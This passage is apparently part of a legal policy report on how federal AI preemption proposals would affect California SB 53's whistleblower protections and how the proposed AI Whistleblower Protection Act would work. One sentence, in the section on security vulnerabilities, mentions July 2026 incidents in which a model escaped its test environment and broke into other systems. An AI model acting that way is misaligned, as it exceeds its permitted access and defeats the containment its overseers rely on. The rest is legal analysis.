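Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 fit that description. An ordinary wrongful discharge claim also fits, although section 9, unlike the June draft, has no separate exception for common law. California's section 1107.1 does not fit, because it applies only to frontier developers.

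The savings clause for general laws does not cover section 1107.1, but that does not by itself mean section 9 preempts it. A savings clause matters only for laws that the preemption clause would otherwise cover, so a state rule that imposes no obligation in the three areas does not need one. If a court found that the monthly update is a disclosure under section 9, however, the savings clause would not protect the update requirement.

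It is harder to tell whether the clauses reach two state provisions. The Illinois Whistleblower Act covers employers generally, but its new sentence on the state's AI act applies only to AI companies, and a court could rule either way on whether that sentence is preempted. Utah's HB 286 would have protected reports of danger to a child, and Keith reports that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Section 9 separately preserves state laws that specifically protect minors from harms arising from AI use, so that part of a new Utah bill might qualify for an exemption that SB 53 does not.

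#### Whether "new" spares laws already in force

The word "new" could matter more than any other in section 9, and the bill does not define it.

On one reading, "new" means adopted after the federal law passes, so states could keep their existing laws but add none. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act would then survive in full, because all three became law before the bill was introduced. The text gives this reading some support, because the June draft barred states from continuing a law "in effect" and section 9 omits those words. The word "enforce" would still have a purpose, since it would stop a state from enforcing a law it wrongly adopted after the federal law passed.

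The main evidence against reading "new" to exempt existing statutes is the sponsors' summary, because every statute it gives as an example of the clause's target already exists. Judges differ on how much weight to give such a summary, which members of Congress do not vote on. Many would give it little weight if they thought the text was clear, but "new substantive obligations" is not clear.

"New" could also mean additional to what the federal act requires. The clause would then preempt state duties that go further than the federal ones, but not those that duplicate them. This reading is plausible because the clause comes at the end of an act that creates its own duties in the same three areas. Courts would have to decide which state duties go further. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, but they define "large" differently. SB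 53 requires revenue above $500 million in a year, while the federal bill requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company could therefore be large under only one of them. SB 53 also requires incident reports to go to California's Office of Emergency Services. A court might consider that a new obligation, even though the federal bill would require the same company to report the same incident to the Commerce Department, and sooner.

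Both readings give the same result for the retaliation ban. California's ban is already in force and has no federal counterpart in the bill, but section 9 could preempt it only if it fell within one of the three areas.

#### How long section 9 would last

Section 9 has no expiry date, and neither does any other part of the bill. In Keith's report of the panel on 1 December, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act and called three years "a lifetime in AI", but the three-year term belongs to the June draft. The bill and the draft are easy to confuse because the sponsors developed the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, reports. States could wait out the three-year term in the June draft, but only a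 further act of Congress would end section 9.

Preemption under section 9 could also continue after the federal duties that justify it end. The bill lets the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. A company that fell below a raised threshold would no longer have to provide a federal framework. States still could not require a framework covering the same disclosures, because section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, regardless of revenue or spending.

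### What employees could still report if SB 53's safety duties fell

Even if the text of section 1107.1 survived unchanged, it could protect far fewer disclosures because of section 9. A covered employee could still report a danger from a catastrophic risk, because that ground does not depend on SB 53's safety duties.

The violation ground, which covers breaches of those duties, would shrink to almost nothing. Unless "new" spares existing laws, section 9 would preempt California's duties to publish model reports, report incidents to the state and send it summaries of risks from internal use, except perhaps where they merely duplicate federal duties. It would probably also preempt the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which regulates what developers disclose. California would have a stronger argument for keeping the duty to follow a published framework, since following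 a framework is conduct rather than disclosure. But it would have to persuade a court to keep that duty after striking down the duty to publish the framework.

Section 1107.1 currently protects an engineer who reports that her company skipped a test required by its framework, even if she believes the model is harmless. If section 9 had preempted the framework duty, the company would not have violated SB 53. She might still be protected, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and she could reasonably believe the state duty still applied until a court ruled otherwise. After such a ruling, that belief would be hard to defend.

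#### Section 1102.5 as a partial substitute

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would fill part of this gap. A large developer that broke its own framework would violate the FRONTIER Act, a federal statute, so the California law would protect the engineer, or a salesperson, who reported the skipped test.

The attorney general could also act on the report. Under the bill, a state attorney general who opts in to receive federal incident reports may, after notifying federal officials, sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause.

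One of this substitute's two weaknesses is timing. Large developers would not owe a federal framework until a year after enactment, but section 9 has no delayed start. For up to a year, California might be unable to enforce its framework duty, with no federal duty in its place. A company could skip a test it had promised to run, and an employee who noticed might have no violation to report.

The federal ban on false statements is also narrower than California's. It covers only statements in the report that accompanies a new model, and only those the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. If an executive misled the public about catastrophic risk in an interview, an employee could report that today as a violation of SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, she would have to report it as a violation of another law, such as one on securities fraud or consumer protection.

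#### The public reporting channel

The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. The channel would cover only incidents, so an engineer who expects next month's model to be dangerous could not use it to report that concern. The bill has a separate channel for catastrophic risk, but only large developers could use it.

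California's section 1107.1 forbids a company to punish a covered employee who uses the channel and has grounds for her report, because it protects disclosures to "a federal authority". The bill itself does not forbid such punishment. The state protection is also a good answer to any claim that section 1107.1 obstructs federal policy, because the Commerce Department would learn more from workers who could write to it safely.

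The bill gives auditors access to a developer's personnel, so their reviews would depend partly on what staff tell them. But section 1107.1 would not protect an engineer who spoke frankly to a private auditor, because SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes federal authorities but not private auditors.

### The floor version of 19 November

Trahan's revised outline would turn section 9 into floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast describes how the floor would work but mentions no provision on employees in the outline. Without the full text, nobody can be sure how a court would compare a state law with the federal one.

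If the revised bill still doesn't mention employees, its floor should not threaten state whistleblower rules, because any state protection would exceed a federal level of zero. Even the monthly update requirement, the rule most vulnerable to preemption under the July text, would probably survive as a stricter transparency duty.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the July text gives 72 hours, so the state deadline would be preempted if the revision keeps the federal one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is broader than the federal ban and would survive. The violation ground in section 1107.1 would therefore still cover much of what it covers now, and employees could report a missed federal deadline under section 1102.5.

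The comparison becomes harder if Trahan adds an employee section, because state and federal rules could each be stronger on different points. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide that a state law is "more protective". At the December panel, Butler argued that Congress could avoid this problem by matching the strongest state protections and letting ordinary conflict preemption settle any direct disagreements. That would work well for whistleblower rules, since a company can comply with several bans on retaliation at once. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that a harmonized national approach is what matters. His concern is stronger for notices and reporting channels, where each state could prescribe its own form, although so far the states have mostly copied California.

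### The executive branch's routes to the same result

The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. MultiState identifies three tactics: attempts at federal preemption, an executive order directing agencies to oppose state laws, and direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Only Congress can enact preemption. The executive order and the political pressure threaten SB 53's safety duties more than its employee provisions, but both could affect workers.

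#### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

With no federal AI statute to cite, the Justice Department's task force would have to rely on the Constitution or existing federal rules. Those arguments work better against publication duties than against retaliation bans. The department might contend, for example, that a duty to publish safety reports compels speech, an argument that doesn't apply to a ban on firing an engineer in retaliation. Requiring employers to notify employees of their rights does compel speech of a sort, but employers have long had to post such notices.

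Employees would lose protection even if a court struck down only SB 53's publication duties on constitutional grounds. The violation ground in section 1107.1 would then lose most of its content, as it would under section 9. Employees would be worse off than under section 9, because there would be no federal duties for section 1102.5 to cover. Their protection would cover little beyond reports of dangers from catastrophic risk and violations of unrelated laws.

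#### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory of implied preemption, it is hard to find a conflict between federal regulation and a whistleblower rule. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and an employee who reports that her company misled the public about a model helps it do so. The commission's example, Colorado's since-replaced AI act, regulated how businesses built and used AI systems, and the theory does not naturally extend to how they treat their staff.

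In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed a court ruling on the task force's challenges or the FTC's theory as something still to watch for. According to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Blackburn's bill would codify the executive order. That would give the administration's campaign the statutory backing it now lacks.

#### Funding and political pressure

To keep the broadband money at stake under Executive Order 14365, a state might repeal or decline to pass an AI law, along with any employee protections in it.

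Utah shows how federal pressure can have that result without a lawsuit or a funding cut. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill". The bill, which included a right to sue over retaliation, had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's account quotes no objection to the right to sue. The letter may not have been the only cause, but this is the clearest case so far of workers losing a protection they might otherwise have had because of federal opposition to an AI law.

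### The proposals compared

No court has applied any of these proposals to a whistleblower law. The table's entries are inferences from the proposals' wording, except where a source is cited.

| Proposal and term | SB 53's bans on retaliation and silencing contracts | SB 53's notices and anonymous channel | SB 53's safety duties, which support the violation ground | General laws such as California 1102.5 and New York 740 |
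|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, ten years | Uncertain; preempted on the Institute for Law & AI's reading | Same | Preempted | Survive (Institute for Law & AI) |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No legal force | No legal force | No legal force | No legal force |
| Blackburn's bill | Uncertain, at serious risk | Probably preempted | Preempted | Uncertain; depends on the final text |
| June 2026 draft, section 121, three years | Probably survive | Probably survive | Largely preempted (Future of Privacy Forum, DLA Piper); release reports might survive | Survive under an express savings clause |
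| FRONTIER Act, section 9, no expiry | Probably survive | Monthly update at risk; the rest probably survives | Mostly preempted, unless "new" spares existing laws | Survive under an express savings clause |
| Trahan's floor version, text unreleased | Survive if the bill stays silent on employees | Probably survive | Stricter duties survive, weaker ones give way (Broadband Breakfast) | Probably survive |
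| Executive order and task force | No direct effect; a court would have to rule | Same | At risk in litigation | No direct effect |
| FTC's proposed statement | No apparent conflict | No apparent conflict | Doubtful legal basis (EPIC) | No apparent conflict |

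## How the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would work

Federal law already protects some AI workers from retaliation, but mostly when they report a suspected breach of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect workers who report security lapses and dangers their employer has failed to address, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department was slow to decide, take the case to a jury in federal court.

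### What federal law already gives AI workers

The closest existing protections come from securities law. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud on shareholders. The Labor Department first read the section narrowly. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the section, objected that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries and affiliates in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court applied it to employees of a public company's contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recount this history as a warning against narrow definitions. Writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk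 Management & Alignment, a think tank, they support the bill but want to amend it.

A safety researcher at Meta could use section 806 if she reported that the company had misled shareholders about a model's dangers, but an engineer at a privately held developer generally could not. The Dodd-Frank Act separately bans retaliation, provides double back pay, and can apply to private companies because they also sell securities. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this ban protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so an employee who tells only her manager has no claim under it.

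The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a contract's wording even if that wording never stopped anyone from reporting. The rule covers only reports to the SEC.

A separate law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects a person from liability under trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

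These protections do little for a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's new model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the company has told investors the truth about it. She has no fraud to report, so the securities laws don't protect her. If her report to a federal official included trade secrets, she could not rely on the 2016 immunity either, because she suspected no violation. Federal law also makes it a crime to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense, but she has no offense to report.

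Employees of federal contractors are the main exception. A 2013 law, now 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A researcher whose company sells models to a federal agency might have a claim, although the company could argue that the danger was unrelated to the contract.

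### What a worker could report

The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, is ten pages long, and its House companion, H.R. 3460, has the same operative section. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, places the bill in a long line of laws for particular sectors, including the nuclear and airline statutes.

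#### Security vulnerabilities

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. A report can qualify even if nothing was stolen and the lapse broke no law. "Emerging" technology means a system at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so a report about poorly guarded weights of a model two generations old might not qualify.

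This definition covers theft by people, including foreign entities. It fits less well when a model escapes from its test environment and breaks into other systems, as in the July 2026 incidents, because no person acquires the technology. A worker who reported an escape would have to show a suspected violation of law or an unaddressed danger.

#### Violations of federal law

The first kind of "AI violation" is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This is very broad and could cover a bank whose lending software discriminates illegally, or a hospital that uses AI to submit false claims to Medicare. The worker does not have to work for an AI developer.

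The category is much narrower for catastrophic risk, because federal law imposes few safety duties on frontier developers. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a test required by its SB 53 framework is reporting a breach of state law. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too, noting that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects reports of a violation of "any law". Without that change, the bill could protect less than some states already do. A coalition letter from Transparency International U.S. (2025) supports the bill but rejects trading it for preemption, partly because under preemption the conduct that workers reported would no longer violate any law.

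#### Unaddressed dangers

The second kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, unlike SB 53, and does not require that the danger involve a single incident or a frontier model.

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model helps untrained users make a toxin. The safety team recommends a filter, but an executive releases the model without one. A researcher could report the decision to Congress under this category without identifying a violation of law.

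The bill protects a worker even if her report turns out to be wrong, as long as she "reasonably believes" that the conduct she reports is a vulnerability or violation. It has no separate good-faith test, but a worker who knew her report was false could not reasonably believe it.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. A salesperson who saw the hidden toxin result would have the same protection as the researcher who ran the test.

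Retaliation includes firing, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", so a company that canceled a former employee's vested equity because she had written to Congress would probably violate it.

The Act defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the worker for her work. This leaves a gap for outside evaluators, who often test a model before release under an unpaid partnership between their organization and the developer. Gitau and colleagues note that such a researcher has no employment relationship with the developer whose conduct she wants to report. She would have a claim against her own organization if it fired her to please the developer, but not against the developer for shutting her out of future tests. A warning she gave to the developer's managers would not count as an internal report, since they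 are not her employer. The proposed amendment would cover anyone to whom a company grants access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Workers could report to:

- an appropriate regulatory official or the US attorney general;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague whom the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or address the misconduct.

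The bill does not limit "agency" to federal agencies, so a worker could argue that the California attorney general's office qualifies. Gitau and colleagues propose naming state regulators and attorneys general, which would remove the doubt. The bill also protects testimony and help in investigations by agencies, the Justice Department or Congress. It does not explicitly protect a worker who helps a colleague prepare a report, or one who refuses an order she thinks is unlawful.

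The Act does not list journalists or the public among the recipients of protected disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would not protect public disclosure of classified information.

### One complaint, from firing to verdict

Suppose the bill is in force by early 2027. On 1 March an engineer in San Francisco tells her supervisor that a storage error would let outside contractors copy the weights of the company's newest model. Nothing changes, so on 15 March she writes to her senator. The company fires her on 1 April and cites poor performance.

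#### The Labor Department stage

She must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill sets no deadline for filing but adopts the procedure in the airline whistleblower statute, which allows 90 days. That limit would probably apply, giving her until 30 June. She files on 3 May.

OSHA currently handles such complaints for the Secretary. Under the bill, the department must notify everyone named in the complaint, including the company. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, investigators usually check that the complaint meets the basic requirements, ask the company for its position and let the worker reply. They may then interview witnesses, review documents and try mediation before writing up their conclusion.

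Under the airline procedure, the department has 60 days to complete its investigation, or until 2 July in this case. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it can order reinstatement at once. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, but an objection from the company does not suspend the reinstatement order. If the department dismissed her complaint and she did not object in time, the dismissal would become final and she could not go to court.

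#### The burden of proof

At the department, the engineer would face the same two-step test as under SB 53: once she showed that her report had contributed to her dismissal, the burden would shift to the company. It is less clear whether this test would apply in court. The bill applies the airline statute's burdens of proof to complaints "filed with the Secretary of Labor" but specifies none for lawsuits, while Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies them to both. A company could argue that because the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, the engineer must prove in court that she would have kept her job if she had not reported. The Supreme Court read similar words that way in a 2013 employment discrimination case. A judge might well reject the argument, since it would make a case harder to win merely because the department was late. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence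 to the bill.

#### Federal court

The 180 days end on 30 October 2027. If the department has not issued a final decision by then, and the engineer's bad faith did not cause the delay, she can sue the company in federal district court from Monday 1 November. Either side may ask for a jury. She can sue even if investigators rejected her complaint, as long as she objected in time and the case is still pending.

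The bill's time limits for lawsuits are badly drafted. A worker cannot sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew or should have known the key facts. On a literal reading, the engineer's time would run out on 1 April 2030, three years after she was fired. Gitau and colleagues read the limit as whichever date is later, which would give her until 1 April 2033. Their reading explains why the bill also has an absolute limit of ten years, which would otherwise never matter. For most workers, the short deadline for complaining to the Labor Department will matter more.

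### What a worker who wins would receive

The relief must include reinstatement with seniority intact, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that cover litigation costs, expert fees and reasonable attorney's fees. The department or the court may add any other appropriate remedy.

If the engineer's salary was $250,000 a year and she won in April 2029 after two years without work, her doubled back pay would be $1 million plus interest. Earnings from another job would probably reduce that amount.

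The bill doesn't mention equity, which is often a large part of an AI worker's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. They concede that the bill as written probably lets workers recover lost equity, but they describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. They propose adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay.

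On those figures, an engineer whose award left out equity would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 in doubled pay for each year out of work, about as much as her ordinary total pay. The main risk is losing a grant that has risen sharply in value, which doubled salary would not come close to replacing. That risk is greatest for senior staff, who are also likely to know the most.

### Waivers, arbitration and other remedies

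Under the bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment may waive or alter a worker's rights. This ban covers agreements that require workers to arbitrate or mediate before seeking relief. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote that the bill would override nondisclosure and arbitration agreements.

The waiver clause mainly helps workers who already know their rights. A company could ask staff to sign a broad confidentiality agreement without violating the clause, and the bill doesn't require the company to tell them that the agreement can't block a protected report. SB 53 bans such agreements and requires notice. Gitau and colleagues would add a rule like the SEC's, making it unlawful to maintain an agreement that workers could reasonably understand as forbidding a report.

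The bill also protects only a "lawful act" and gives no immunity from trade secret claims. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires a suspected violation of law, but the bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" without making it illegal. A company could therefore argue that a researcher who sent Congress confidential test results to show such a failure had acted unlawfully. Her best defense would be the waiver clause, though that clause covers contracts, not trade secret law.

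S. 1792 contains no clause that preserves or displaces other federal or state remedies, or that requires a worker to choose among them. Its waiver clause refers only to "the rights and remedies provided for in this section". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has the same wording and omission. By contrast, Sarbanes-Oxley provides that its whistleblower section does not diminish an employee's rights under any other federal or state law.

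### Section 113 of the June 2026 draft

Representative Obernolte sponsored H.R. 3460 before he and Trahan released their draft, and section 113 of the draft copies most of that bill. The main changes are to what a worker may report.

| Point | S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 | Section 113 of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Security lapses | Protected, even if lawful | No separate protection |
| Breaches of federal law | Related to or committed during development, deployment or use of AI | Related to development, deployment or operation of AI |
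| Dangers that break no law | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Only through a reference to the law for federal employees |
| Everyday products with AI built in, such as word processors | Excluded from "artificial system" | No exclusion |
| Workers covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Same |
| Recipients | Federal officials, agencies, Congress, superiors, colleagues able to act | Same |
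| Procedure | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days; jury trial | Same |
| Relief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, costs | Same |
| Waiver and forced arbitration | Barred | Same |
| Other remedies | No clause | No clause in the section |
| Expiry | None | None |

Without the security category, an engineer who warned that thieves could copy a model's weights would need to identify a federal rule that the lapse broke. The draft would create some such rules by imposing transparency and audit duties on frontier developers, and any worker could report a breach of those duties as a violation of federal law. Section 113 would therefore cover a skipped test in more cases than S. 1792 would on its own.

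Protection for workers who report dangers that break no law depends on a cross-reference to the law for federal employees. Section 113 protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of that law. One covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The other protects federal employees who refuse to obey an order that would require them to break the law.

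A court could read this as giving private AI workers the same rights. Section 113 would then protect more than S. 1792, since a worker could report a danger without showing that her employer had failed to respond to it, and could refuse an unlawful order. But those paragraphs are written for federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a company could argue that a private engineer cannot make a disclosure "under" them. If a court agreed, section 113 would not protect reports of lawful dangers. If the drafters meant to give private workers these rights, they could have copied the wording of the paragraphs instead of citing them.

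In the U.S. House of Representatives draft, the preemption clause and the audit requirement expire after three years, but section 113, the worker protection, has no end date. If Congress let the other two lapse, section 113 would still protect workers, but there would be fewer federal duties whose violation they could report.

#### H.R. 8516

A third vehicle is H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced with Obernolte on 27 April 2026. Its "AI Whistleblower Protection" subtitle has a section of definitions and another with the same title as the main section of S. 1792, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB8516* (2026) lists S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 as related bills. The shared section title and Obernolte's involvement suggest that the text is similar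 to that of S. 1792, but the June draft uses the same title and has a different list of reportable matters from S. 1792.

### How the Labor Department handles similar complaints

The bill relies on a procedure that the department already uses for other whistleblower laws. As of May 2026, OSHA's published outcome tables ran through fiscal 2023. The percentages below combine all determinations from fiscal 2018 to 2023.

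| Law | Determinations | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to federal court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 1.1% | 19.4% | 58.0% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Airline statute | 484 | 2.7% | 16.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Trucking statute | 1,946 | 1.4% | 22.4% | 63.0% | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| Nuclear statute | 159 | 1.3% | 27.0% | 57.2% | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 1.1% | 24.0% | 56.9% | 1.7% | 16.3% |

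Sarbanes-Oxley is the best comparison because, like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it lets workers move to court after 180 days. OSHA counts both upheld complaints and settlements as positive outcomes for the worker, and about one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints ended in one or the other. Investigators formally upheld only 9 of 803. Most workers who get anything at this stage get a settlement, and OSHA's tables do not show how much the companies paid.

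A high dismissal rate does not prove that the department treats workers unfairly. Some complaints are late, and others come from workers whom the law does not cover or whose employers had good reasons to fire them. The tables also omit what happened after a worker asked for a hearing or sued. But they do show that an AI worker should not expect the investigation itself to vindicate her.

#### Time and staff

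OSHA's tables don't show how long cases take, so the best clue is the share of workers who moved to federal court. In Sarbanes-Oxley cases that share was 11%, and those cases had generally gone 180 days without a final decision, three times the 60 days allowed for an investigation. The share of slow cases must be higher than 11%, since some workers wait longer than 180 days but stay with the Labor Department.

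OSHA received 18,160 cases between fiscal 2018 and 2023 and completed 18,717, so it did not fall further behind. Conn Maciel Carey reports 3,352 new complaints in 2025, up from an average of 3,027 a year over that period.

OSHA's whistleblower staff shrank from the equivalent of 141 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 to 114 in fiscal 2026, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. If complaints stayed at the 2025 level, each employee's share would rise from about 24 to 29. These figures are rough because not every employee investigates cases.

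The Labor Department also wants to move 24 whistleblower laws, including the airline and securities laws, from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights. The budget request would transfer 38 positions and leave OSHA with 76 for workplace safety complaints. Conn Maciel Carey notes that this division of staff roughly matches the workload, since about 30% of complaints arise under the 24 laws. The AI bill names only the Secretary of Labor, so the department could assign AI complaints to either office. If the move went ahead, AI complaints would most naturally go to the new office, whose investigators would have to handle disputes about model security and pathogen tests as well as complaints about railroads, food and pipelines.

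### Objections to the bill

#### The danger standard

Employers and supporters both consider the danger standard vague, for opposite reasons. Fisher Phillips warned companies that they might face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards that a worker considers insufficient or "other subjective concerns". A company can't be sure in advance which complaints about safeguards the law will protect.

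Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who files a complaint must show that the company punished her for a report. The company does not have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, and it may still overrule her. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" excludes general unease about AI. Gitau and colleagues point out that it comes from the earlier Whistleblower Protection Act and has three decades of case law behind it.

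Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defeat her claim by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

They somewhat overstate the burden, because a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The words are a bigger problem for early warnings. If an engineer finds a danger in the morning and tells her supervisor at noon, the company has not yet had time to respond. If the supervisor fired her that afternoon, the company could say that there was no failure for her to report. She might answer that the firing was itself an inappropriate response, but it came after her report. Deleting the words would solve this and take little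 protection from employers, who would still have the "substantial and specific" test.

#### No reward and no fine

The bill offers no financial award to a worker whose warning proves right. The SEC, by contrast, pays eligible whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. A worker who expects never to be hired in the industry again may decide that double back pay does not justify the risk. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* makes a related point about California's law, arguing that few workers can risk their livelihoods without a way to recover their losses.

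Double back pay partly addresses that complaint. The SEC pays whistleblowers out of the penalties it collects from wrongdoers. The AI bill imposes no penalty for ignoring a danger, so under that model a successful warning would usually produce no money to share. Rewards would work best for reports that a company had broken a federal duty that carries its own fine.

The bill also has no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues argue that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose civil penalties for each violation of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organization. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $200 million. They would also make willful retaliation a crime, with up to one year in prison, or five if the worker had disclosed a danger to public safety. Executives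 would take such penalties seriously, but companies might also become afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern, even for poor performance.

#### The slow start

Even a worker with a clear case must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, which upholds about 1% of complaints. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, she can go to court, and workers do use the equivalent rule in Sarbanes-Oxley. The department's investigation costs her much less than a lawsuit, and it may produce a settlement.

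Six months can still be too long for a worker to wait. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to issue temporary orders keeping her in her job while the case continues, as SB 53 allows. The department could also order early reinstatement, but only after its investigators found in her favor, which they seldom do.

Workers on employer-sponsored visas have less time than other workers to wait for the department's investigation. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, so she might have to leave before the investigation ends. The bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such a worker stay and work for up to two years at a time while her complaint is pending, if she can credibly show that retaliation has put her status at risk.

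They would also presume retaliation when a company punished a worker within 90 days of her report, unless the company could rebut the presumption. California's SB 497 already has a similar rule for some state claims. In the San Francisco example, the company dismissed the engineer 17 days after her letter to the senator, so it would have had to explain the dismissal from the start. The presumption would not shorten the process, but it would make more cases strong enough to settle early.

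## Whether federal protection would replace what states provide

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not by itself replace any state protection. It contains no clause that displaces state remedies, and under *English* a federal remedy alone does not usually displace them. A worker would lose state protection only if Congress also passed a preemption clause that covered it. Most workers would therefore gain if Congress passed both federal bills. The workers whom SB 53 protects best would lose the most if Congress passed a broad ban without a whistleblower law.

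### Four workers under four sets of laws

Suppose four people work for the same large frontier developer in San Francisco, and the company dismisses each of them for making a report.

- A safety evaluator finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill thousands in one release. The company has broken no rule. She writes to the California attorney general.
- An infrastructure engineer, who has no safety duties, finds that outside vendors could copy the weights of the newest model. Nobody has done so yet. She writes to her senator.
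- A contractor, whom the company pays directly to test models, finds the same pathogen problem and tells the manager who supervises him.
- A marketing employee learns that the company hid a failed test from the public, and gives the documents to a journalist.

The table compares the law in December 2026 with three alternatives. It uses the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act and, for the whistleblower bill, S. 1792 as introduced. For the broad ban, it uses the wording of the 2025 moratorium, interpreted as preempting every AI-specific state law but leaving general laws in place.

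| Worker | Law today | FRONTIER Act alone | FRONTIER Act with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Broad ban, no federal whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator, to the state attorney general | Protected by section 1107.1 | Probably still protected by section 1107.1 | Same, with a possible federal claim as well | Probably unprotected |
| Infrastructure engineer, to Congress | Doubtful | Doubtful, though easier to show a violation after a year | Protected by federal law | Probably unprotected |
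| Contractor, to a manager | Unprotected in California | Unprotected | Protected by federal law | Unprotected |
| Marketing employee, to a journalist | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

#### The safety evaluator

Section 1107.1 closely fits the evaluator's case because her job, the subject of her report and its recipient all qualify. The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt her claim, because section 9 covers what developers must disclose, and her right to report a danger does not depend on SB 53's safety duties.

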